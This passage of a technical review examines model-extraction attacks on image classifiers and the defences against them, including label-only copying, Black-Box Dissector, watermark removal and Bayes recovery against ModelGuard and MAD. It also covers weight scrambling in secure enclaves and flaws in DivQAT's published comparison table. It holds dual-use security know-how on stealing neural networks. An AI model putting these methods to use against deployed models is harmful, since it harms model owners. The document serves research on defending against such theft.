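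The best label-only copies came from a smoothing attack, which sends several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each picture and averages the answers. This takes more queries and doesn't always work. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, smoothing gave a copy with only 61.0% accuracy, compared with 83.8% from plain labels. Another attack produced a label-only copy with 85.2% accuracy, 2.2 points below the undefended result.

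Labels can also help an attacker remove a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets the owner recognise a copy. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) copied five watermarked CIFAR-10 networks. The label-only copies were 80% to 83% accurate, and for one older method the watermark's success rate fell from 39.9% to 8.9%.

### Black-Box Dissector

Adaptive Misinformation and ordinary MAD can change the top class, so a label-only attacker receives some false labels. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack that works well despite these defences. The attacker finds the region of a picture that most influenced the copy's answer, covers it and queries the victim again. For example, a bird classifier might first return "Anna hummingbird" and then, with that region covered, "common yellowthroat". The attacker has learned the runner-up class, which the full probabilities would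 have revealed.

The attacker also trains the copy on the copy's own average predictions on randomly masked images, which makes it less likely to memorise false labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30,000 queries. AM is Adaptive Misinformation, shown at three confidence thresholds, and the numbers after MAD are its L1 budgets.

| Network | No defence | AM, 0.5 | AM, 0.7 | AM, 0.9 | MAD, 0.5 | MAD, 0.8 |
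|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.6 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| KnockoffNets copy | 74.4 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 58.0 |
| Black-Box Dissector copy | 80.5 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |

At the strongest setting of Adaptive Misinformation, the victim lost 6.4 points of accuracy and the Black-Box Dissector copy lost 6.1. With MAD's larger budget, the victim lost 2.1 points and the copy lost 1.2. In both cases, the defence harmed the owner's customers at least as much as the attacker. Much of the copy's resistance came from training on its own answers. Without that training, its accuracy under the strongest setting of Adaptive Misinformation fell to 61.8%.

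Lee and colleagues suggested that a label-only copy might be less useful for designing images that fool the victim, because the copy takes longer to learn the victim's full output distribution. This is less reassuring given the Black-Box Dissector results, in which images designed on a copy with the victim's architecture fooled the undefended victim 76.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for images designed on a KnockoffNets copy.

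### Labels from a DivQAT network

Khaled and colleagues say they consider only attackers with full access to the output probabilities. The limit on defences that preserve the top class doesn't strictly apply to DivQAT, because its training changes some of the victim's labels. On CIFAR-10, DivQAT raised the victim's error by 4.5 points. A label-only attacker would copy some of those extra mistakes, but the owner's customers would also get them.

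The most important missing test is a data-free attack that uses only labels. DivQAT's best results were against DFME and MAZE, which rely on output probabilities to generate their queries. MISLEADER also did well against DFME, but a data-free attack using only labels produced a much better copy of the defended model. If the same happened with DivQAT, it would lose much of its lead over Deception on house numbers and traffic signs.

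### Estimating the original probabilities

An attacker who knows the defence may be able to undo part of it before training the copy. In Tang and colleagues' framework, the victim computes a clean answer y and the defence turns it into ỹ. The attacker applies a recovery function r to ỹ and trains the copy on r(ỹ). Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the same defence and repeat queries without limit.

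The best possible recovery, measured by average squared error, is the Bayes estimator:

r*(ỹ) = E[y | ỹ]

The estimator returns the average of all the clean answers that could have produced ỹ, weighted by how likely each one is. Reverse Sigmoid, for example, turned both (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.97, 0.00001, 0.03) into about (0.82, 0.11, 0.07). If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the estimator would return (0.935, 0.04, 0.025). The L1 distance from this average to either clean answer is 0.08, while the answer the attacker received is 0.16 from one and 0.30 from the other. The attacker doesn't have to identify the correct clean answer, a step Lee and colleagues had considered impractical.

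There is also a limit on how well any recovery can work. For N answers with K classes each, Tang and colleagues prove that

average of ‖r(Ỹ) − Y‖² ≥ (NK / 2πe) × e^(2h/NK)

where Y and Ỹ are all the clean and altered answers together, and h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the clean answers remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. Suppose the attacker wants to recover a single probability and knows only that it lies somewhere in an interval of width 0.2, with every value equally likely. Then h = ln 0.2, and the bound is 0.2² / 2πe = 0.0023, a typical error of 0.048. Guessing the middle of the interval gives a typical error of 0.058, so even unlimited computing power could improve on that guess only slightly.

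The bound holds for every defence, but it protects the owner only if the defence leaves the attacker with a lot of uncertainty. A defence whose formula is easy to reverse leaves very little uncertainty, even if it changes the probabilities a great deal.

### The two versions of ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues built two defences from this framework. Both keep the top class and stay within an L1 limit.

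ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the answers as returned. It makes each answer as misleading as the limits allow by moving probability to the victim model's lowest-probability classes. With an L1 limit of 0.6, the cat photograph's probabilities change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.60, 0.08, 0.32).

ModelGuard-S is designed to leave the attacker uncertain by returning the same output for many different clean answers. It keeps a list of past answers for each top class and returns the first one within the L1 limit of the new answer. If there is none, it adds the new answer to the list and returns it unchanged. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the list for "cat" contains only (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). A new answer of (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) is 0.30 away, so the user receives (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) again. An answer of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) is 0.80 away, so the user receives it unchanged and it joins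 the list.

Returning the nearest answer on the list instead of the first would distort answers less, but it would leak information. As the list grows, the same picture could get a different answer the second time, and the attacker would then know that the picture's clean answer lies near a boundary between the two. When Tang and colleagues tested this on pictures of everyday objects, 2,335 of 50,000 answers changed on a second query. Averaging the two answers cut the recovery error for those pictures by about a third.

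Tang and colleagues call this process quantization, but it groups a network's answers rather than storing its weights in 8 bits. An 8-bit network doesn't automatically get the same protection. Even rounding probabilities to one decimal place, which is far coarser than 8 bits, lowered the best copy's accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.0 points.

### How earlier defences fared

The table gives the percentage accuracy of KnockoffNets copies of the bird classifier, which was itself 82.2% accurate. All the defences except Adaptive Misinformation kept the top class and had an L1 limit of about 1.0. In D-DAE, an older attack, the attacker trains small networks, applies the known defence to their outputs and trains another network to undo the changes. The partial Bayes attack finds altered outputs in a large lookup table and averages the matching clean ones.

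| Defence | Answers as returned | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 57.7 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| MAD | 49.9 | 49.1 | 60.9 | 71.2 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1 | 49.1 | 23.1 | 67.7 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 55.6 |

Partial Bayes removed all the protection of the three earlier defences and most of ModelGuard-W's. Chen and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10, where the attack raised the copy made under MAD from 84.6% to 87.2%, close to the 87.4% reached with no defence.

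However, these results overstate what a real attacker could do. To keep the lookup table manageable, Tang and colleagues filled it with answers close to the victim's true answers, but an attacker wouldn't know the true answers. The result for Adaptive Misinformation deserves the least weight, because the attacker would also need the owner's misinformation network to reproduce the false answers.

D-DAE is a fairer test because the attacker trains it on their own networks. It improved the copies under Reverse Sigmoid and MAD on all four victims. On everyday objects, the copy's score under MAD rose from 66.2% to 80.2%, close to the undefended 83.0%. Under Adaptive Misinformation, D-DAE made the copy worse on three of the four victims. An attacker can therefore realistically recover much of what MAD hides, but there is little evidence that this works against Adaptive Misinformation.

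Lee and colleagues had much less success when they trained a network to undo Reverse Sigmoid, probably because they used far more noise. Tang and colleagues found that the earlier defences began to resist partial Bayes only at distances above about 1.5, where the probabilities are of little use to customers.

ModelGuard-S held up best among the defences that return probabilities. On three of the four victims, the best copy made against it was 0.6 to 1.5 points less accurate than the best copy made from labels alone. That can't reflect better protection, because ModelGuard-S returns the correct top class and an attacker could run the same smoothing attack on those labels. Its benefit is to customers, who could still use the confidence scores to pick out unfamiliar images with an L1 limit of up to 0.75, which they can't do with labels alone.

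ModelGuard-S would also suit a small device. It needs no second network and little extra computation, and a thousand stored answers from a ten-class network take up 10 kilobytes at one byte per probability. But the stored answers, like D-ADD's history, have to survive a restart, or the device's owner could always get the clean answer by restarting it.

### Recovery against Deception and DivQAT

Tang and colleagues didn't test Deception, but Deception applies Reverse Sigmoid's noise to each answer separately, so the same lookup method should work on it. The DivQAT tests limited Deception's L1 distance to 0.6, well inside the range where recovery worked against Reverse Sigmoid. Deception's lead on the CIFAR data sets may therefore depend on the attacker neither knowing nor guessing its settings.

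DivQAT is harder to attack in this way because the network computes only one answer, with no clean version to recover by reversing a formula. An attacker could still try to estimate what an ordinary network would have returned. As in D-DAE, they could train pairs of ordinary and DivQAT networks on public images, then train another network to convert DivQAT answers into ordinary ones. This might work if DivQAT changes every network in a similar way, for example by making it overconfident, but would probably fail if each training run changes the scores of unlikely classes differently. Khaled and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

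Combining DivQAT with Deception gave the widest error gaps against KnockoffNets. An attacker who could undo Deception's formula would recover the DivQAT network's output, and the gap would shrink to what DivQAT provides alone.

### Reading the network from the device

Khaled and colleagues address only attacks through an API, not side-channel attacks, which exploit physical signals from the hardware. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channel. Leaving out side channels is reasonable for a server in a locked building, but less so for a smart doorbell, which an attacker can buy and take apart.

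If the weights are stored without protection, an attacker can read them and get the victim model itself, with its full accuracy, without training a copy. Output defences don't prevent this, and neither does DivQAT, because it produces the weights of a working classifier.

The usual protection is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose memory other software can't read. It is typically too small and slow to run a large network, so many designs leave scrambled weights on the ordinary processor and keep the key in the isolated part. *MirageNet* describes one such method, ConvShatter, which splits each group of weights into a private remainder and a mixture of shared random weights.

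A single weight of 0.30, for example, can be split into 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40. The ordinary processor receives only 0.10 and 0.40. For an input of 2, it computes 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.40 × 2 = 0.8. The secure area, which alone holds the factor 0.5, then computes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which equals 0.30 × 2. ConvShatter also adds decoy weights and shuffles the order.

*MirageNet* scores each scheme by dividing the accuracy of the attacker's copy by the accuracy of a copy made from queries alone. A ratio of 1 means that the exposed weights don't help the attacker. The ratio was 2.60 without protection, 1.95 to 2.44 for three older schemes, 1.14 for GroupCover and 0.56 for ConvShatter. A ratio below 1 can't reflect extra protection, because the attacker could ignore the weights and use queries alone, so the attack on ConvShatter must have been poor. The paper is also an unfinished draft with placeholder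 text in its abstract, so its exact figures deserve little trust.

This protection slows the network down. *Amulet* (2025), which also scrambles the weights, reports that inference takes up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected graphics processor, but is about 2.2 times faster than with the best earlier method. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, describes other ways to divide the work, such as HybridTEE, which runs the sensitive parts of a network in a secure area on the phone and the rest in a secure area on a remote machine. A very small 8-bit network might fit entirely inside the device's secure area, which would make scrambling unnecessary.

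Even with a perfect secure area, a thief can still send queries, so the owner still needs an output defence or a network trained to resist copying. Deception's formula would also have to run inside the secure area, while DivQAT needs no extra step. With either defence, free queries make label-only, smoothing and data-free attacks much more practical than they would be against a paid API.

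## How well the published comparison table holds up

The measurements behind the *DivQAT* table come from several papers, most of which tested full-precision networks on data-centre GPUs. They support most of the marks for speed, but the marks for distortion and training are harder to defend.

### Fast inference

In 2023, Khaled and colleagues timed five of the six defences on an NVIDIA Tesla P100. The table gives the average time per query in milliseconds, with the number of classes in brackets.

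| Defence | CIFAR-10 (10) | House numbers (10) | Traffic signs (43) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Birds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deception | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GRAD² | 4.09 | 4.39 | 14.47 | 21.83 | 44.17 |
| MAD | 58.02 | 59.12 | 225.50 | 499.09 | 121.4 |

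The paper reports that Deception is 37 times faster than GRAD² and more than 527 times faster than MAD. Both ratios are for CIFAR-10: 4.09 / 0.11 = 37.2 and 58.02 / 0.11 = 527.5. GRAD² took 41 times as long as using no defence, and MAD took 580 times as long.

The table's crosses for MAD and GRAD² are clearly correct, but the inference-time ratios are much less certain. The undefended bird classifier appears to be as fast as the others, although it is a larger network and its images have 49 times as many pixels. A graphics processor works in the background, so a program that stops its timer before the processor finishes records only the time needed to hand over the work. If that happened here, the undefended times are too short and the ratios are too large.

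*Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the ratios also depend on how many images arrive at once. An undefended network can process a batch in parallel, while the published MAD code runs the backward passes and the search one image at a time. For a single image and K classes, MAD needs one forward pass, K backward passes and the search. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, MAD with ten classes takes 11 to 21 times as long as no defence, plus the time for the search.

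Guo and colleagues used an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, to time MAD, Adaptive Misinformation and a defence that uses several networks. They measured slowdowns of 1.98 to 25.4 times. The largest is presumably MAD's, and it is close to the single-image estimate. A doorbell that classifies one picture at a time would probably slow down by about that much rather than by 580 times, though even a 25-fold slowdown is too much for most small devices.

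The energy figures from 2023 also give smaller ratios. For all the CIFAR-10 queries, the graphics processor used 0.13 watt-hours with no defence, 0.17 with Deception, 0.18 with Reverse Sigmoid, 0.42 with GRAD² and 2.79 with MAD. MAD used 21 times as much energy as no defence, and GRAD² used about three times as much.

The energy figures and the times can't both be right for the same 50,000 queries. At 58.02 milliseconds each, the attack's queries would take 48 minutes, and 2.79 watt-hours over that time is an average of only 3.5 watts, less than a data-centre graphics processor draws when idle. MAD still ranks last and GRAD² second to last on both measures.

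GRAD² should take about three extra forward passes regardless of the number of classes. In the 2023 tests, however, its time rose fivefold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, although the images were the same size and the victim models were of the same type. Mazeika and colleagues found a sevenfold rise on a newer processor, from 0.04 to 0.28 seconds. Neither paper explains the increase, but perhaps the code does some of its work class by class. MAD's times should rise with the number of classes, and they do up to 100 classes, but they fall by three quarters for the bird classifier, which has 200.

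The other defences are too close in speed to rank. Both formulas nearly doubled the time on traffic signs but added at most 0.01 milliseconds on CIFAR-100, where they have more classes to process, so the increase on traffic signs is probably measurement noise. Adaptive Misinformation took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as inference without a defence, so its tick is the least well supported in the column.

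DivQAT's tick is reasonable, but no published timing supports it, and none of the times above were measured on an 8-bit network or a small device.

Whether a defence is fast enough also depends on where it runs. On CIFAR-10, GRAD² would meet the 5-millisecond standard that Mei and colleagues applied to D-ADD, at least for a service that customers reach over the internet.

### Auxiliary models

It is unclear from the column heading whether an auxiliary model counts if the owner needs it only during training. If the column covers only networks that run alongside the victim model at inference, all six marks are correct. If it also covers networks used in training, DivQAT loses its tick because its training uses the original full-precision network, and only Reverse Sigmoid and Deception keep theirs.

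For small devices, it is more useful to count only the auxiliary models that run at inference. DivQAT needs its original network only during training, so that network never has to fit on the device. MAD, by contrast, uses a random surrogate that needs no training but has to run for every query.

Khaled and colleagues also write in the 2023 paper that Deception needs half the memory of most of the other defences. They give no memory measurements, and the figure holds only if the extra network is as large as the victim.

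### Low perturbation

The papers disagree about how much distortion is acceptable. Khaled and colleagues lowered their L1 limit from 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in the DivQAT tests. Mazeika and colleagues left out results above 1.0, a value they call conservatively large. *DivQAT* describes distances above 1 as high and cites Khaled and colleagues' 2023 paper, but that paper's example of a high distance is 1.2.

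The ticks and crosses in the perturbation column also reflect the setting used rather than the method itself. Every defence has at least one setting for its strength, such as MAD's L1 budget or DivQAT's α, which an owner can adjust until the distortion is small. Reverse Sigmoid has a cross in this column, but in the DivQAT tests it was adjusted to meet the same 0.6 limit as Deception and DivQAT.

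Khaled and colleagues set Deception's confidence threshold equal to β, so a higher β strengthens the noise but, in the printed formula, applies it to fewer answers. When β is above 1, the formula adds no noise, because no probability can exceed the threshold. They nevertheless varied β up to 1.5, which is another sign that the printed formula may not match what they ran.

The column would make more sense if it showed how much protection each defence gives for a fixed amount of distortion. Tests by Mazeika and colleagues allow this comparison for four of the six defences. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the stolen model's error at an L1 distance of 0.5. "Random" mixes the victim model's output with a randomly chosen wrong class.

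| Victim | Attacker's images | Random | Reverse Sigmoid | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Related | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Less related | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Related | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Less related | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| Birds | Related | 10.4 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
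| Birds | Less related | 15.8 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.0 |

Reverse Sigmoid gave the least protection of the four defences in every row, which is the best reason for its cross. It did no better than random changes on CIFAR-10 and worse than them on the bird images. But MAD, which has a tick, was almost as weak on CIFAR-10. The table also leaves out that Reverse Sigmoid rarely changes the top class, while the other methods can turn right answers into wrong ones.

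Two defences with the same L1 distance can differ in how useful their answers are to customers. Orekondy and colleagues compared Reverse Sigmoid with MAD-argmax, the variant of MAD that keeps the top class, on handwritten digits at an L1 distance of 1.0. The entropy of the answers averaged 3.02 bits under Reverse Sigmoid, equivalent to an even split among about eight of the ten classes, and 1.79 bits under MAD-argmax, equivalent to an even split among three or four.

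The tick for Adaptive Misinformation appears to describe how much the defence changes the answers given to honest customers, which Kariyappa and Qureshi did not measure. They reported distortion only for the attacker's queries, as a Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Integrated in training

Adaptive Misinformation has a cross in this column even though it uses outlier exposure, and Guo and colleagues write that it "needs to jointly train the victim". "Partly" would be a fairer mark, because the false answers still come from a second network at inference.

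The table omits Nasty Teacher and another training-based defence, Isolation and Induction (InI), which Guo and colleagues published two years before DivQAT. InI trains the victim alongside a practice copy, and its loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy.

One part applies MAD's idea during training. For each training image, it compares the update the copy would get from the true label with the update from the victim's answer. It trains the victim to make the two updates point in different directions, by lowering the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier example of a copy with two weights, the true label "cat" gives the update (2, 0). The victim's answer (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) gives (1.70, 0.06), and the cosine is 0.999. The answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) gives (0.80, 0.20), and the cosine falls to 0.970.

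The other part uses images from an unrelated task in place of the attacker's queries. It trains the victim model to give outputs on these images similar to those the practice copy already gives, so that a real attacker would learn little from its outputs.

InI reduced the accuracy of KnockoffNets copies from 79.6% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.9% to 9.7% on CIFAR-100, while the victims' accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points. But on CIFAR-100, a copy trained only on the victim's predicted labels reached 22.0%, compared with 27.4% without a defence, so the attacker did better by ignoring the probabilities.

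InI adds no computation at inference and needs no second network after training. It would get at least three ticks by the standards applied to DivQAT. Guo and colleagues did not report an L1 distance or test a quantized network, so DivQAT may still be the first to combine such a defence with quantization.

### Comparing results across papers

No study has tested all six defences under the same conditions. Comparing DivQAT with MAD, for example, requires combining results from different papers, and these results differ even without a defence. The table shows four tests of KnockoffNets against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, with errors in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

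| Source | Victim's architecture | Victim's error | Stolen model's error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues | VGG16 | 8.0 | 21.3 | 13.3 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 6.0 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 20.5 | 15.2 |
| Khaled and colleagues, DivQAT tests | ResNet-18 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 4.2 |

In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GRAD² raised the stolen model's error from 10.2% to 17.5% while lowering the victim's accuracy by one point. That was a good result for that setup, but 17.5% is still lower than the error of the undefended copies in the table's other three rows.

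The DivQAT victim made three times as many mistakes as Guo and colleagues' victim, although both were ResNet-18 networks. A likely cause is the difference in training, since Khaled and colleagues trained the DivQAT victim for 50 passes through the data and Guo and colleagues trained theirs for 150. In 2023, Khaled and colleagues wrote that they used the same training settings as Mazeika and colleagues, but they list 0.01 as the initial learning rate (the size of each training step). Mazeika and colleagues used 0.01 only for birds and 0.1 for the CIFAR victims.

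Even the ranking of two defences can change from paper to paper. Three groups compared MAD with Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as queries and capping the victim's accuracy loss at between one and two points. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, MAD raised the stolen model's error by 7.7 points and Adaptive Misinformation raised it by 3.1. In the 2023 tests by Khaled and colleagues, the figures were 3.4 and 2.9. Guo and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 13.5 points for MAD and 26.8 for Adaptive Misinformation.

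The headings for house numbers and traffic signs in the 2023 results are probably swapped. The size of the errors already suggested this, and the Reverse Sigmoid results support it. Khaled and colleagues write that Reverse Sigmoid raised the stolen model's error on traffic signs by up to 79% when they limited only the victim's error. The column labelled as traffic signs also limits the L1 distance, which can't increase the maximum rise, yet it shows a rise of 98%. The column labelled as house numbers shows a rise of 65%, which fits. The headings in the timing table seem to be right, since MAD takes about four times as long on traffic signs, which have about four times as many classes.

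Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, propose rules for comparing attacks, based on 47 papers about stealing image classifiers. They sort attacks by what the attacker knows. The attacker's images can come from the same source as the victim's, the same kind of problem, an unrelated problem, or a generator. The victim can return labels, probabilities or explanations of its answers, and the copy can have the same architecture as the victim or a different one. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and they consider a comparison fair only between attacks in the same combination. The most common combination contains at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter contain none.

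Much of the evidence behind the published table is not comparable by this standard. Lee and colleagues' attacker had images from the same source as the victim's training data, but most of the KnockoffNets attackers did not. Orekondy and colleagues gave the copy the same architecture as the victim, but the main comparison in the 2023 paper used ResNet-34 copies of ResNet-18 victims.

Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend reporting both networks' accuracy and how often the copy agrees with the victim, and training the victim until it performs about as well as those in earlier work. The DivQAT tests measure this agreement, but their CIFAR-10 victim performs much worse than the earlier ones.

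DivQAT's best results are against two data-free attacks that each use 20 million queries, or about 400 for every image in CIFAR-10's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical against complex tasks, citing a survey in which many deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries and most could not be queried at all. Their doubt applies less when the attacker owns the device.

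These rules cover attacks, but Oliynyk and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop guidelines for evaluating defences, including tests against attackers who adapt to the defence, as is already standard in research on doctored images.

### A replacement for the ticks and crosses

The table below replaces the marks with measured values for CIFAR-10, the data set on which the papers overlap most. The times are the 2023 figures for full-precision networks on the Tesla P100, where an undefended query took 0.10 milliseconds. The last three columns give the percentage points added under KnockoffNets over an undefended network of the same precision. The full-precision tests used an L1 limit of 0.9 and a maximum rise of one point in the victim's error, while the 8-bit tests used an L1 limit of 0.6 with no limit on the victim's error.

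| Defence | Time per query, ms | Extra network | Changes the victim's training | Stolen model's added error, full precision | Stolen model's added error, 8-bit | Victim's added error, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 58.02 | Surrogate, at inference | No | 3.5 | Not measured | Not measured |
| GRAD² | 4.09 | Surrogate, at inference; needs training on the attacker's queries | No | 3.5 | Not measured | Not measured |
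| Adaptive Misinformation | 0.14 | Misinformation network, at inference | Partly | 1.9 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 0.10 | None | No | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 0.11 | None | No | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| DivQAT | Not measured | Original network, in training only | Yes | Not measured | 3.1 | 4.5 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as Deception's lead over MAD and GRAD², are too small to rank the defences. DivQAT has its worst error gap on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 results show it at a disadvantage.
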